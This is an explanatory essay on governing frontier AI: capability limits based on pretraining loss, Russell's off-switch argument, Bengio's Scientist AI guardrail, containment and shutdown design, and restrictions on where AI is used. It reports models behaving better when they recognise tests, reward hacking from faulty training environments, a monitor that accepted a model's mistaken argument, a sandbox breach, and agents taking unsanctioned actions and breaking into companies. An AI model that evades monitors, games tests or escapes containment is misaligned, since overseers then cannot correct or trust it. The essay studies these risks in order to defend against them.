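Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's article and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He agrees that people must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, and he considers loss an excellent research tool. But he thinks it would work badly as a limit, mainly because it doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

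Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the OpenAI figures he used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the minimum it can probably do, but not the maximum. A safety limit has to restrict the maximum, so this objection is hard to answer with perplexity alone. But Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements", and the table is a good reason to include some.

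A company could also make its pretraining loss look worse than it is. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's post, says that developers could do this without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how they end pretraining. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. A company could lower its score on a broad test of finished models only by selling a worse product or lying. Perplexity is a proxy for capability, and companies under a limit would have an incentive to exploit it, just as a model has an incentive to exploit its grader.

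Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting only pretraining could make AI less safe. Companies would start with smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which can make reward hacking worse. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, says the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

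Kaplan supports this objection with audits of four models that went through the same later training. 机器之心 reports that their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell as model size increased, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If this pattern holds more widely, a limit on pretraining could make objectives worse as well as reduce capability. But four models are very few, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

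Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan agrees but expects monitors to improve along with the models. Anthropic's experience gives some reason for doubt, since one of its monitors accepted Mythos 5's mistaken argument that it was in a simulation.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's strongest internal model scores 186.3 on the company's index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. A limit on that index might therefore restrict Anthropic first, so self-interest doesn't obviously explain Kaplan's preference. The comparison is rough because Anthropic tested its models in their best internal settings and has no score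 for OpenAI's unreleased model.

Limits on finished models leave companies free to keep finding better ways to train them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, fears that this knowledge would accumulate until the limits ended, and would rather cap computing power. A cap on single training runs might not slow companies down. California and New York use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single training run to decide which models are advanced enough to regulate, but according to 机器之心, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than that, including some of the most capable. Kaplan regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments use so much of it, so a cap on all of a company's computing would slow it down.

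### Machines that are unsure what people want

Those who blame objectives would rather change what a machine pursues. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues, argues mathematically that such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off.

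Suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks has a 70% chance of being worth 4 points to its owner and a 30% chance of costing her 6. Doing nothing is worth zero. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the expected value is:

(0.7 × 4) − (0.3 × 6) = 1

If the robot waits, and the owner switches it off whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.7 × 4, or 2.8. The robot does better by its own standard when it leaves the switch alone, because the owner has information it lacks. Russell's coffee robot has no such reason to leave the switch alone, because it is certain that only fetching coffee matters and so can't learn anything from somebody who reaches for the switch.

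The argument depends on the owner making better decisions than the robot. If she makes the wrong choice some of the time, waiting is worth less, and how many mistakes the robot will tolerate depends on how confident it is:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting for a perfect owner | Owner's error rate above which the robot goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
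| 70% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 1.5% |

A robot that is completely certain of what its owner wants gains nothing by waiting for the owner's decision, even if the owner never makes mistakes. More intelligence could therefore weaken this safeguard, because a better learner becomes confident sooner. Yudkowsky has raised a version of this objection, arguing that a machine that has learned all it can about human preferences no longer has any reason to defer.

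If the robot's confidence is justified, it serves its owner best by ignoring her when she is mistaken. The danger is unjustified confidence, as when a robot that never considered that its owner might care about the cat becomes 99% sure of a plan that harms the cat. Russell proposes starting the machine with a very wide range of possible preferences, so that it never rules out the true ones. This helps, but it partly brings back the difficulty of listing everything people might care about.

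The mathematics behind Russell's design applies only if designers can give a machine the aim of satisfying human preferences. Current training rewards behaviour, which leaves developers to guess which aim produced it. A model could learn to ask permission because graders like it, and stop asking when it predicts that its answers won't be graded. Still, the design shows that instrumental convergence has exceptions, and it identifies what an objective must include for a machine to accept correction.

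### Prediction without goals

A more drastic remedy is to build AI that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate how probable each theory is. Another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate the uncertainty of its answers.

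Scientist AI differs from an ordinary language model in how it treats text. If a suspect says in a police interview that he was at home all evening, a language model trained on the transcript learns to produce similar statements. Scientist AI would treat the transcript as evidence that he said it, and then estimate how likely it is to be true. It would have no incentive to please or deceive the person asking.

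People could fairly easily turn such a system back into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve some goal and carries out that action. They would have a commercial reason to do so, because a company that wants its software repaired will pay more for a system that repairs it than for one that predicts which repair would work. OpenAI, for example, deliberately trained its research model to be persistent. Banning agents would run into the same problems of competition and enforcement as limiting capability.

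Bengio and his colleagues therefore also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block it if that probability was too high. In an earlier paper, Bengio and others suggest basing the estimate on the most pessimistic theory that fits the data reasonably well. Suppose one theory has a probability of 70% and implies a 0.1% risk of harm, while another has a probability of 30% and implies a 5% risk. The average risk is about 1.6%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2% would allow the action if it used the average, but block it if it used the more pessimistic theory.

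This answers much of the objection about competition, since companies could keep their agents. Some competitive pressure remains, because false alarms cost money. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a guardrail catches 99% of harmful actions but blocks 1% of harmless ones, only about one blocked action in 100 is harmful. A company in a hurry would be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking.

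In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in donations, to develop the idea. The case for the guardrail depends on how well it performs against capable agents, including ones that try to disguise what an action will do.

### Treating AI as a hazardous technology

If any powerful technology can escape control, people can borrow safeguards from industries that already manage dangerous technologies. These safeguards don't require anyone to know an AI system's goals or agree on how intelligent it is.

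Containment is the most familiar safeguard, but isolation that holds one model may not hold the next, as OpenAI found in the Hugging Face breach. Crane engineers allow for such surprises by leaving a *margin*, making the crane strong enough to lift more than it ever should. An AI company could similarly test a sandbox against a more capable model than the one it will hold, or give the test agents far more computing time. This is difficult for a company's most capable model, since the company has nothing stronger to test with. It could instead remove some of the sandbox's walls and test whether the rest hold.

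Shutdown systems should also work independently of whatever they shut down. Canadian CANDU reactors have two shutdown systems. One drops rods into the core and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons, so a fault in the rods doesn't disable both. At Chernobyl, the automatic shutdown and the operators' button relied on the same rods. A command telling an AI agent to stop depends on software that the agent may be able to alter. Using separate equipment to cut off the agent's power and network connection doesn't depend on that software, but it won't stop copies running elsewhere.

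Nuclear regulators also set numerical targets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of less than one severe core accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation. An AI company could set a similar target for its agents, such as one serious breach in 10,000 runs. The company would need about 30,000 test runs without a serious breach to be 95% confident, from tests alone, that it had met this target. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 tests. Even 30,000 clean runs would prove little about a model that could recognise a test, because it might behave differently in real use.

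This last problem applies to the whole approach. AI companies can also borrow methods from security engineers, who plan for an opponent, but nobody has experience of containing an opponent more capable than every human expert. The safeguards are most dependable for systems that are not yet that capable, so they are a good way to gain time, but work on objectives is still needed.

### Confining AI to safe domains

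Acemoglu would extend containment from the laboratory to the economy. As Gans describes his position, he would restrict where people use AI rather than put guardrails in its training, and would treat AI systems more like human-made pathogens than everyday tools. Although Acemoglu blames the way companies train their models, restricting use rather than improving training makes sense if he doubts that companies can or will remove the distortions.

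Gans accepts that the approach would be reasonable for someone terrified of an epidemic, but he objects that it stifles experiment. He argues that if governments had confined AI from the start, most people would never have used it, the few organisations with permission would have done all the experimenting, and start-ups would have had little chance. He admits to a bias here because he has a start-up himself. He would let people use AI and deal with problems as they appear, much as societies have learned to live with human distortions.

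Fixing problems after they occur works when the damage is limited and someone notices it. A chatbot that gives bad advice about a spreadsheet meets both conditions. An agent that breaks into companies may go unnoticed, and two of the victims in the Anthropic case hadn't noticed the intrusion. Nobody could learn from an irreversible loss of control. Societies also learned to live with people who had roughly equal abilities and couldn't copy themselves.

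Acemoglu and Gans could both be right about different uses. Walls around power grids, AI research and laboratories that handle dangerous viruses would not affect most start-ups. Drawing the boundary would still be hard, because a general-purpose agent that books flights may also be able to hack. A wall would then have to restrict what the agent can access as well as its stated purpose.

### Measures that make sense under all three diagnoses

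People who disagree about the source of the danger can still agree on some safeguards, for different reasons:

| Measure | If capability is the danger | If objectives are the danger | If loss of control is a general hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a system only the access it needs | Reduces what it can get done | Reduces the harm a wrong objective can do | Keeps one failure from reaching the next system |
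| A shutdown system it can't alter | Ends a run that shows unexpected abilities | Lets people correct the objective | Stops a runaway process |
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Find out how capable unreleased models are | Look for misbehaviour that training rewarded | Correct mistaken beliefs among the staff |
| A delay before a new model does AI research | Slows the growth of capability | Gives time to find a wrong objective before the model helps to build its successor | Gives people time to react |

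Restricting access probably has the smallest drawbacks of these safeguards. ExploitGym's tasks didn't require the internet or a shared message board, so better isolation would have been a small burden for OpenAI compared with the breach. The drawbacks are larger in ordinary use, because an agent has to open a customer's e-mail to answer it.

The delay comes from a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Kaplan would combine with his own measures. As Faisal describes it, a company that trained a model that advanced the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. If a company trained such a model every two months and waited ten days each time, it would lose about a sixth of the time it could have used each one. That is a considerable loss in a race, although Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted delays voluntarily. In late November, Anthropic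 put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

Evaluators are needed because, as Leveson's approach to safety makes clear, people can't control a system if they are wrong about how it behaves. According to 机器之心, both companies have committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees. That would give them far more than the six days Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI. An evaluator who already worked there could have asked about the agents' message board in May, weeks before the breach.
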